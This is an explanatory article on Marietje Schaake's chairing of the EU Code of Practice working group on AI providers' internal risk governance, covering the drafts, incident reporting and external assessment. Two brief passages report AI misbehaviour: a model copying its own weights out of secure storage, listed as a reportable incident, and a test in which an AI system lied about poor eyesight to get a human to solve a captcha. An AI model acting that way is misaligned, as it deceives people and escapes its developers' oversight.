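# Marietje Schaake as chair of Working Group 4 of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

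## Who is Marietje Schaake, and why was she chosen to chair the group?

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch specialist in technology policy, a former Member of the European Parliament (MEP) and a fellow at Stanford University. From September 2024 to July 2025 she chaired Working Group 4 of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI ("the Code"), which AI companies may sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Her group worked on how those companies manage risk internally. She was unpaid and worked with two vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without written approval from the AI Office, the European Commission department that ran the process. As a result, there is little public record of her role.

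### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's first proposal, from 2021, did not cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Large language models are the usual example. Legislators added a chapter on these models and their providers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

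The European AI Office recruited participants and chairs in July 2024 through its *Call for Expression of Interest*, which briefly summarizes what providers must do. Article 53 requires all providers to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the authorities on request, and give certain information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they present systemic risk.

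Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack, and track, document and report serious incidents, meaning grave harms or security breaches that involve the model. These duties took effect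 in August 2025. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines, and gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These duties are broad. A company could take "assess and mitigate" to require anything from a short memo to a whole department. The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, and Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate its drafting.

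That arrangement was a political compromise. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) describes how France, Germany and Italy feared that rules on the models themselves would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the Parliament wanted a full legal framework. (Kai Zenner ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss and had worked on the negotiations; Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati.) The compromise was to put obligations in the law and use codes and technical standards to specify them. Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, had suggested using a code of practice, borrowing the idea from the EU's 2022 code on disinformation.

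Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other adequate means how it does so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not conclusively prove it. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, about two months after the statutory deadline, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed it as adequate on 1 August. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written its own common rules, and that possibility gave providers a reason to take part. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final text. The Commission's page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral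 AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### The working groups and the work of a chair

The AI Office divided the drafting among four working groups. On 30 September 2024, it named their thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in an announcement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

| Group | Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert (co-chairs) | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
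| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical mitigation of systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Internal risk management and governance of providers | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Working Group 4 had the least technical assignment of the three groups on systemic risk. The call asked it to identify and detail providers' "policies and procedures to operationalise risk management in internal governance", including how they track, document and report serious incidents and what corrective measures they might take. Group 2 was to work out how a company finds risks, Group 3 how its engineers address them, and Group 4 how to make both part of company routine. The three groups ended up writing the Safety and Security chapter together.

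A chair had to moderate the group's discussions, synthesise the participants' comments and deliver a good draft on time. The chair also had to handle agendas, workshops and progress reports. The AI Office warned applicants to expect weekly commitments and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but the work ran three months longer.

There was a lot of input to synthesise. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and a public consultation had already received almost 430 submissions. The first draft was based on those submissions. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the final number of contributors at over 1,000. In each round, participants could speak at the group's meeting or comment in writing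 within two weeks. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the AI Office justified by noting that the Code is mainly addressed to them.

The chairs did more than "synthesise". Zenner and Kutterer called them the "de facto pen holders", which seems right, because they did not have to reach consensus and could include rules that many participants disliked. Their power was limited by the AI Office, which gave legal advice throughout, and by the need for a text that at least some providers would sign. The office had also planned to make one chair the coordinator of all four groups but never did, which presumably left more responsibility to each group's chairs.

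### Schaake's career before the Code

Schaake's background is in politics rather than AI research. She was elected to the European Parliament in 2009, at 30, for the Dutch liberal party Democrats 66, and served two terms, until 2019. She worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology, often where they overlapped. In December 2012 the Parliament adopted her report on a "digital freedom strategy" for EU foreign policy. She later pushed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology through the EU's legislation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Her work on export controls is arguably the part of her parliamentary record closest to the Code, because both concern a company's responsibility for what others may do with its product.

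She also worked on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In April 2014, she won the Parliament's support for amendments that wrote the principle into telecommunications legislation. When the Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced her arrival in 2019, it credited her with having "initiated" the EU's net neutrality law, which is generous because EU laws normally start with a proposal from the Commission.

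Two smaller roles from those years are also relevant to the job. She sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group that drafted eight norms against aggression in cyberspace. Until 2018 she chaired a task force at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, on how companies and researchers in Europe should disclose software vulnerabilities. Disclosing a security flaw raises similar questions to reporting a serious incident with an AI model about who should tell whom, how soon, and how much.

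At Stanford she became the first international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and an international policy fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Her Stanford HAI profile, *Marietje Schaake*, shows that she followed the AI Act from before its first draft. In June 2020 she led a group of Stanford students and contributors that sent the Commission recommendations on its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the bill. A year later she wrote an explainer of the bill. She also co-wrote a brief on governing open foundation models with Bommasani, later a vice-chair of Working Group 1, and eight others. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed her to his advisory body on AI. By the time of the Code she was writing a column for the *Financial Times*. Her book *The Tech Coup*, a case for holding technology companies to account, came out in September 2024, the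 month she was appointed chair.

### How her record fits the criteria

No public statement explains why the AI Office picked Schaake. The office chose from experts who had volunteered by 25 August 2024, so she presumably applied. Its reasons can only be inferred by comparing her record with the published criteria. The call listed expertise, ability to do the job, and independence, and the announcement of 30 September added geographical diversity and gender balance.

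Schaake has expertise close to the group's subject, but not directly in it. The AI Office wanted chairs who could synthesise "highly technical submissions", and it accepted professional experience and publications as evidence. The AI papers on Schaake's Stanford page deal with regulation, open models and international cooperation, but none is about how an AI company runs its own risk management.

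Schaake fits the criteria much better on ability. The call asked for people who had already handled comments from many parties or moderated large discussions, which MEPs do regularly. She had also been the liberal group's coordinator on the trade committee, where the job is largely to get colleagues to agree on a position. A month before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer wanted chairs with technical, socio-technical or governance expertise who had also run committee work "on a European or international stage". Few of the thirteen appointees meet that second requirement as well as she does.

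Independence is harder to judge from outside. The call ruled out any financial "or other interest" that could affect a chair's impartiality, and applicants had to declare their direct and indirect interests. The AI Office said it might publish the declarations of those it appointed, but no declaration by Schaake appears to be public. SCAI's *Marietje SCHAAKE* (2023), a biography from a conference on AI in Singapore, places her on the boards or advisory boards of non-profits: the China research institute MERICS, the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Observer Research Foundation and the digital-rights group Access Now. This is consistent with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in which the chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests. A seat at a campaigning organisation might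 still count as an "other interest", and the AI Office has not said how it treated such seats. The criteria also did not exclude people with strong opinions, such as Schaake, whose book is subtitled *How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley*.

On the last two criteria, Schaake was the only Dutch national among the thirteen and one of five women. She was also the only woman among the three chairs who dealt with systemic risk. As an EU citizen with a post at an American university, she suited a panel that needed both European credentials and credibility in California.

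Most of her colleagues came from computer science or AI governance research. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, Samwald researches AI at the Medical University of Vienna, and Oliver has a doctorate in AI from MIT. Schaake is the only one of the thirteen whose official biography includes elected office. Her vice-chairs had much of the expertise she lacked. Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies AI regulation and the responsible development of the most advanced models. He had also worked in the UK Cabinet Office and as a consultant at EY Sweden, which gave him some experience of how large organisations are run. Reuel was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, working on technical AI governance. The AI Office most likely wanted a politician to run the group and two researchers to make sure its work was sound, but nobody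 involved has confirmed this.

### Questions about the choice of chairs

In July 2024, before there were any chairs, some MEPs were worried about the drafting process and urged the AI Office to make it inclusive by involving civil society, academia and businesses, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). In late August, Zenner and Kutterer wrote that they thought the chairs' independence would be crucial to the credibility of the drafting. They pointed to the EU's first code on disinformation, from 2018, which many auditors had found too weak and which was revised under an independent academic chair. They also expected the selection to be awkward, because the AI Office had to balance nationality and gender while many leading experts on AI safety worked outside the EU.

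The chairs' appointments were expected in mid-September. A week before the opening session there was still no list, and three MEPs from different parties, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, sent the Commission a written question. They asked how it was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so short a time. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The MEPs were also concerned about the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

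Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* noted that the Commission released the names on the day of the opening session and had not yet answered the MEPs. Parltrack's *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists a question from Hahn on the same subject, dated 5 December 2024. Either the September question took ten weeks to reach the register or she asked again. No answer has come to light. The closest is a sentence in the Commission's announcement that gives selection criteria for all thirteen experts but does not explain why any particular one was chosen. The list partly addressed the MEPs' concern about international expertise, since most of the chairs and vice-chairs worked at institutions outside the EU.

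A sharper objection came in April 2025, when the drafting was well advanced. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, argued that the academics leading the work often had no legal expertise or experience of technical standards, and that neither the Parliament nor the member states had a proper say. The claim about the Parliament and member states goes too far. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the Parliament invited the chairs in December 2024 and a subgroup of the AI Board met them in January 2025, although a meeting falls well short of oversight. The complaint about expertise has more merit, since only the copyright chairs were lawyers. Schaake studied sociology, American studies and new media, but she had spent ten years amending EU legislation, which is closer to legal drafting than anything in the official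 biographies of Bengio or Samwald.

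## What did Working Group 4 write, and how much of it is Schaake's?

Working Group 4's contribution has its own heading, "governance risk mitigation", in the first two drafts of the Code. From the third draft on, the chairs listed the commitments of all three systemic-risk groups together, and the final chapter does not show which group wrote what. The measures in the first two drafts are therefore the best guide to what Schaake's group worked on.

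### Three drafts and a final text

Drafting began in October 2024, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November. It contained little detail, and the chairs included open questions where detail was missing, such as what a serious incident is and who would make a suitable outside assessor. They received 354 responses and published the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December. They admitted that they had had little time between the feedback and the new draft, and warned that anything in it could still change, including the parts they had left unchanged.

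The second draft introduced "key performance indicators", concrete tests of whether a company was keeping a commitment. One tested whether the company had appointed a chief risk officer. The third draft, which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates to 11 March 2025, had no indicators. The chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

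The second draft had 19 commitments on systemic risk, and the third had 16. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, including Schaake, 2025), the final text of 10 July, has ten. Several of the old commitments became parts of others, so the shorter list doesn't by itself mean weaker rules, but some of the governance measures did get weaker.

### What happened to the governance measures

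The first draft had eight measures under the governance heading.

| Measure in the first draft | Place in the final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for systemic risk among executives and the board | Commitment 8 | Kept, with much more detail |
| Yearly check on the company's safety framework | Measure 1.3 | Merged into the rules on the framework |
| Independent expert assessment | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 | Moved to the rules on risk assessment, and narrowed |
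| Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 | Kept, with deadlines added |
| Whistleblowing protections | Measure 8.3 | Weakened to examples of good practice |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Partly merged, partly dropped |
| Documentation | Measure 10.1 | Kept |
| Publication of frameworks and reports | Measure 10.2 | Weakened to summaries, where necessary |

The second draft changed the yearly check to a six-monthly one. The final text returned to a yearly check, with an extra one whenever a company has reason to think its framework no longer works. The second draft also required the company to present the results to its board and send the AI Office its assessment of whether the framework was adequate. Measure 1.3 of the final text contains neither step.

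Two of the first draft's notifications disappeared from the final text. In one, companies committed to estimate the computing power for a training run in advance and notify the AI Office if that amount would put the model in the systemic-risk class. Little was lost by dropping it, because Article 52 of the AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission of such models. The other required companies to warn the AI Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise", and nothing in the final text replaces it. That seems a real loss, since a company can have good reason to worry long before it has an incident to report.

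The duty to publish shrank in stages. Under the first draft, companies would publish their frameworks and safety reports, minus anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs then let them publish model or system cards instead, the documents companies usually release with a new model. The final text calls for summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In practice the company will be the first to judge what is necessary, so this is one of the weakest duties in the chapter.

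### What a signatory must do

A signatory has to write two kinds of document. One is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. The framework defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and the protections needed at each tier. It also gives an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

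The other document is a Model Report, normally one for each model. In it, the company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company must then update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

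Commitment 8 deals with who is responsible for all this. The first draft had only two sentences on the subject, one about executives and one about the board. In the second draft, the chairs filled it out with the "Three Lines model" from the auditing profession, which separates the people who take risks from those who monitor them and those who check that the monitoring works. The final text no longer names the model but keeps its structure:

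- A committee of the board oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or product development "own" the risks that their work creates, and assign parts of that responsibility to the managers below them.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the system works and reports to the board.

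A signatory must give each of the four jobs to somebody, but it doesn't have to use this arrangement. If it does, it is presumed to have complied. A company with an unusual structure can assign the jobs differently and defend its choice, and a small company can give the oversight job to a single board member. The chairs loosened the wording in the second draft after participants pointed out that companies divide responsibility in different ways.

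Under Measure 8.2, the company's leadership must monitor whether the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 then commits the company to a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to verify. Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of what would indicate one, including leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

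Protection for employees who raise concerns began as a separate commitment but ended up in that list. The second draft restated the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive for companies with more than 50 employees, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. The third draft had a shorter commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports. In the final text, non-retaliation is only the last of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. A company that sacked an engineer for talking to the AI Office would therefore struggle to claim such a culture, but it would not have broken an explicit promise.

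The directive still applies in the cases it covers, so employees do not have to rely on the Code alone. But the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs pointed to the "limitations of current legal protections" in a joint statement published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. They may have weakened the commitment because of legal advice rather than by choice, although they have not said so.

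### An example: stolen model weights

The final text treats the theft of a signatory's model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the company's safeguards. The text also covers unauthorised access to the weights, and a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The second draft relied on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention security breaches, so it was unclear whether a theft alone would count.

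If the company uses the standard arrangement, the executive responsible for the risk, possibly the head of research, manages the response. A security team handles the breach itself, the chief risk officer monitors how the company is dealing with it, and the board's risk committee oversees them all. The chapter doesn't specify who signs the report to the authorities, but presumably the executive managing the response does.

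The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. If the company resolves the incident on 20 July, the timetable looks like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The company becomes aware of the theft |
| 6 June | Deadline for the initial report, five days later |
| 4 July | Deadline for an intermediate report, if the initial one went in on 6 June. Another would be due at least every four weeks while the incident lasted |
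| 20 July | The company resolves the incident |
| 18 September | Deadline for the final report, 60 days after the incident was over |

The initial deadline applies even if the company only suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood", and it allows delay only in exceptional circumstances. Weekends presumably count, because the chapter uses "business days" elsewhere but not here. In the initial report, the company gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response to the theft and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come in a later report.

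If the thieves then used the model to cause further harm, other deadlines would start when the company learned that its model was involved. The company would have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

If the theft undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must also update the Model Report and may have to reassess the framework. If it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, although this would not affect the stolen copy. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years, compared with 12 months in the second draft.

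Commitment 9 doesn't require the company to tell its customers or the public about an incident, or to report a near miss, such as a theft that its security team stopped in time. The first draft covered near misses, but the second only encouraged companies to report them. In the final text, near misses are mainly a reason to review the framework or the Model Report, and background for reports on actual incidents.

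### The dispute over external assessment

The most contested governance measure concerned outside experts. The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the AI Act did not provide for such audits.

The chairs summarised the providers' objections in the European Commission's second draft. Providers argued that external assessment was still a young field, which matters because a company that must wait for one of a few qualified evaluators may have to delay a release. They also feared the measure would become a "de facto pre-approval regime". If a company can't launch without an outside assessment, the assessor could gain something close to a veto, which the AI Act does not give even to the AI Office. Providers also thought some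 assessments would be onerous and unnecessary.

Other participants instead wanted mandatory testing before every release or stricter rules than the first draft had proposed. The think tank interface (2025) later argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes and would help European innovation by providing assurance. The integrity argument is stronger, because a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to interpret its own test results generously.

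The chairs sought a compromise. The second draft exempted a company from outside assessment of a given risk if it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. To address fears of pre-approval, the chairs made the Model Report due at launch rather than before it, and clarified that companies could disagree with the assessors. The third draft required external assessment before release unless the model was "sufficiently safe".

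The final text keeps external evaluation as the default, with two exceptions. A company can skip it for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A company can also skip external evaluation if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why it used no outside evaluator.

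So a signatory that releases a substantially more capable model must let outsiders test it if it can find suitable ones, but it does not need their approval. This addresses the worry about a veto fairly well. The exception for failed searches addresses the worry about scarce evaluators, though a company might be tempted not to search very hard. The chairs gave a public call open for 20 business days as one example of a serious effort.

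Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is about as safe as a reference model or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

The scope did shrink, however. The first draft suggested that independent experts might review a company's framework and safety report as well as its model. Appendix 3.5 covers only tests of the model, and external auditors of the company's risk management have a role only "if available" or "as appropriate". That was a significant concession for a group whose subject was how companies govern themselves.

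### Who wrote it?

The title page of the Safety and Security chapter lists nine authors, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups, but does not show who wrote which part. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, shows that Working Group 1 did divide its share. It has the names of Oliver and Bommasani on the transparency chapter and those of Peukert and Castets-Renard on the copyright chapter.

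The first two drafts show roughly how the work was divided among the working groups. Their opening statements assign "governance risk mitigation" to Working Group 4, so it is reasonable to credit Schaake's group with developing the measures under that heading. Commitments 8 and 9 of the final text, on responsibility and incidents, come directly from those measures, as do the rules on documentation and publication in Commitment 10.

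By July 2025, the labels no longer matched the working groups. The final glossary counts the framework and the Model Report as "governance mitigations", which makes them look like Working Group 4's work. But in the first draft, the framework came before the sections of all three groups, and the safety report was under technical mitigation, which was Bengio's subject. External evaluation moved the other way, from governance to the rules on testing models.

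The participants' comments and the AI Office's legal advice also shaped the text, and all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statement of every draft. The chapter's authors wrote in their joint statement that they had dealt with "challenging legal constraints" and "difficult trade-offs", but did not say which rules these affected. With no coordinating chair above them, the nine authors presumably had to settle disagreements among themselves. Because they did not need consensus among the participants, they are jointly responsible for their choices, including the unpopular ones.

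None of the text can be credited to Schaake alone. She chaired the group and put her name to every version, but no public document shows whether she, Anderljung or Reuel drafted a particular measure, or who argued for it. Because of the confidentiality declaration, they are unlikely to explain who did what before July 2030. Without that information, neither the weaker protection for whistleblowers nor the five-day deadline for reporting a theft is good evidence of her own views.

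## What has Schaake said in public about the Code?

Until 10 July 2030, the confidentiality declaration keeps Schaake from saying much about how the Code was developed. It presumably covers who proposed a measure and what companies told the chairs in their workshops. She can still discuss what is already public, such as the drafts, the final text and companies' decisions to sign. She can also argue about how the EU should enforce its laws, as she has in most of her known remarks since the appointment. Her silence about a particular measure is therefore not evidence that she liked or disliked it.

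### Before the appointment

In 2023 the Dutch historian Maarten van Rossem asked Schaake how afraid people should be of AI, in an interview his magazine published as *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy") (Willemse, 2023). She said some experts warned of the end of humanity, while others wanted to avoid alarmism and look at what algorithms and mass data collection were already doing. She said she did not belong to the "alarmist school", but she explained its argument that a system might pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it ignored things any person would take into account, and that it might act in ways its makers had not foreseen. As an example, she described a test in which an AI system had to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The system asked for help on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and claimed to have poor eyesight.

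Schaake was most bothered that a few companies held all the information about the largest and most widely used algorithms. Independent scientists could not test what those systems did, which made public debate about policy much harder. She said outsiders also had great difficulty verifying predictions of catastrophe, some of which came from eminent people, but she did not claim that the predictions were wrong.

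Her more concrete worries were about democracy. Most democracies have laws against discrimination, but people can't tell whether a system is discriminating against them if they can't see how it works. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and blamed such problems partly on a government that trusted algorithms more or less blindly. The politicians responsible eventually faced consequences, she said, but the companies hardly did. She wanted global oversight, and independent checks on AI companies' research. She also backed a Stanford proposal for a public supply of data and computing power on the scale needed to build large models.

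Schaake therefore believed before she joined the drafting that companies should let outsiders check their work and should be accountable for the damage it does. Letting outsiders check is close to the external assessment that her group later worked on. But she was talking about algorithms in general, including those that governments buy, while the Code covers only general-purpose AI models.

### The chairs' joint letters

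Schaake co-signed a letter at the front of each of the Code's three drafts. The letters show what she was prepared to defend in public, but not what she would have written alone.

With each letter, the chairs set out the principles they were following. Proportionality mattered most in practice. A measure had to be suitable and necessary for its purpose, without placing an excessive burden on companies relative to that purpose. Rules would be stricter where the possible harm was severe, even if the risk was uncertain, and smaller companies would get simpler ways to comply where appropriate. The chairs also wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent. In the preamble to each draft, they had signatories recognise that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" them of responsibility for systemic risks.

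The emphasis changed between drafts. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, included support for the "AI safety ecosystem" among its principles. In the second draft, a month later, the chairs wrote instead of an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI", which is closer to the language of the AI Act. They also added a principle on innovation, under which companies should compete to improve how they manage risk, and the Code should recognise a less burdensome method if a company could show that it was at least as safe. The flexibility in Commitment 8 of the final text reflects the same idea.

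The chairs said in their letter for the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, that they had focused on "streamlining" the structure, clarifying, adding essential details and simplifying. They had reason to simplify, since the text had grown from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second, but the third draft's section on safety and security alone still ran to 61 pages. The chairs also cut an example of an "if-then" rule, which would have required a company to put certain protections in place if it found a certain capability in its model, but they kept the idea in the risk tiers of the Safety and Security Framework.

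In all this, the chairs assumed that there would be only a few models with systemic risk and few companies making them. In the second draft, they warned that if this proved wrong, they might have to change the Code significantly, for instance by reserving the heaviest duties for the models with the largest or most severe risks. By the third draft, they thought information from the AI Office had confirmed the assumption. This helps explain why they were comfortable asking so much of each company.

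In all three letters, the chairs also promised to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". That promise is compatible with the confidentiality declaration if it means publishing drafts and explaining the reasoning behind them. The chairs did both, but they did not make their discussions with one another public.

In 2023 Schaake told Van Rossem that her concrete worry about AI was its impact on democracy. The third draft of the Code, which she signed, made companies' work on such risks optional. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote in alarm to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They complained that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list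 of risks was mainly Working Group 2's responsibility, and the chairs did not mention the change in their opening letter. If Schaake objected in private, the declaration would prevent her from saying so.

### Other statements during the drafting

Schaake kept speaking about technology policy during the drafting. In March 2025 she was a guest on a podcast by Robin AI, a legal software company, which introduced her as someone who "plays a part in implementing" the AI Act. The topics it listed included Big Tech's resistance to oversight and AI-driven fraud and bias. The company also promoted the episode with the message that responsible governance is the key to growth, which may not be her own view.

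Better evidence comes from May 2025, when the Code was already overdue. Schaake wrote a short paper, *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (Schaake, 2025), for a Dutch Senate expert meeting on Big Tech and the resilience of democracy. She based it on *The Tech Coup* and mentioned neither the Code nor the AI Act. Her subject was the Netherlands' dependence on American technology at a time when President Trump was openly hostile to Europe.

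She argued that digitalisation nearly always means privatisation, so each new technology that society adopts, most recently AI, gives companies more power. Companies decide what people may say online, and they build and defend critical infrastructure. In her view, power on that scale erodes the rule of law unless something of similar strength counters it. She accused Meta of encouraging a trade war to punish the EU for fining it under competition law. She also warned that the United States could use Europe's dependence on American technology companies as leverage, or even as a weapon. She wrote that Europe urgently needed to enforce its technology policy properly, but that this enforcement would come under pressure.

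The paper also repeats her complaint about access to information. She wrote that companies use intellectual property rights to hide their business models and choose for themselves whether to report how much water and electricity they use. According to the paper, some use other names to conceal their identity when they seek permission for a data centre, and independent academics struggle to test companies' claims or products. She concluded that government needs to know far more about technology, because governing well without that knowledge is extraordinarily hard. The Model Reports that signatories now send to the AI Office address part of this problem, although she didn't make the connection.

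### After publication

On 5 September 2025, eight weeks after the Code came out, Schaake discussed it on a podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. This is her longest known discussion of the Code, but no transcript has surfaced. The programme description, The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025), gives only the topics and their starting times. Nearly twelve minutes went to the development and drafting of the AI Act and the Code, followed by how the Code helps companies demonstrate compliance, and then systemic risks. So the declaration did not keep her from talking about the drafting in some form, but the description does not show what she thought of the result.

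She commented on the Code directly six weeks later, in a podcast from the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Most of the conversation, *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), is about social media and Europe's dependence on American companies. Schaake mentioned the Code while comparing American reactions to two EU laws. She said the Trump administration fiercely opposed the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and that the AI Act drew less criticism. She said American companies had even committed to the Code, "because they understand that their consumers are in Europe". She added that anyone who wants to do business in Europe has to obey the law, whether they sell toys or AI.

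That is a good explanation of why American companies comply with the AI Act, but a weaker one of why they signed the Code. A company can keep its European customers without signing, so the benefits the Commission promised signatories were probably a major reason companies signed. xAI's decision to sign only one chapter also suggests that companies weighed the parts of the Code separately.

Schaake thought the Digital Services Act provoked more anger than the AI Act did because social media companies are the means of influencing elections and public debate. Another, simpler reason may be that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were new and the Commission could not yet impose fines under them, so American companies had little to complain about. She partly acknowledged this, noting that the White House had used strong words about AI regulation and that its attitude to the AI Act might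 change.

Her strongest remarks were about enforcement. Courtney Radsch, the guest host, asked how Europe should respond to doubts over whether it would enforce its digital laws, including the AI Act. Schaake replied that the doubt itself was harmful, because a democratically adopted law loses credibility and legitimacy if people can't be sure the EU will enforce it. She said Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had "essentially censored" a commissioner by urging her not to talk about a competition case against Google. She thought the Commission had not yet decided how strictly to enforce the laws or what it might negotiate with Washington. She wanted it to enforce them "no matter who is pushing back".

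This puts her firmly against weakening the AI Act through lax enforcement under American pressure. She did not discuss whether the Parliament and the member states should delay or amend the Act, which they would do through the same democratic process she was defending. She also didn't mention the change to the third draft that had alarmed the seven MEPs, or say whether the final Code was strict enough on companies.

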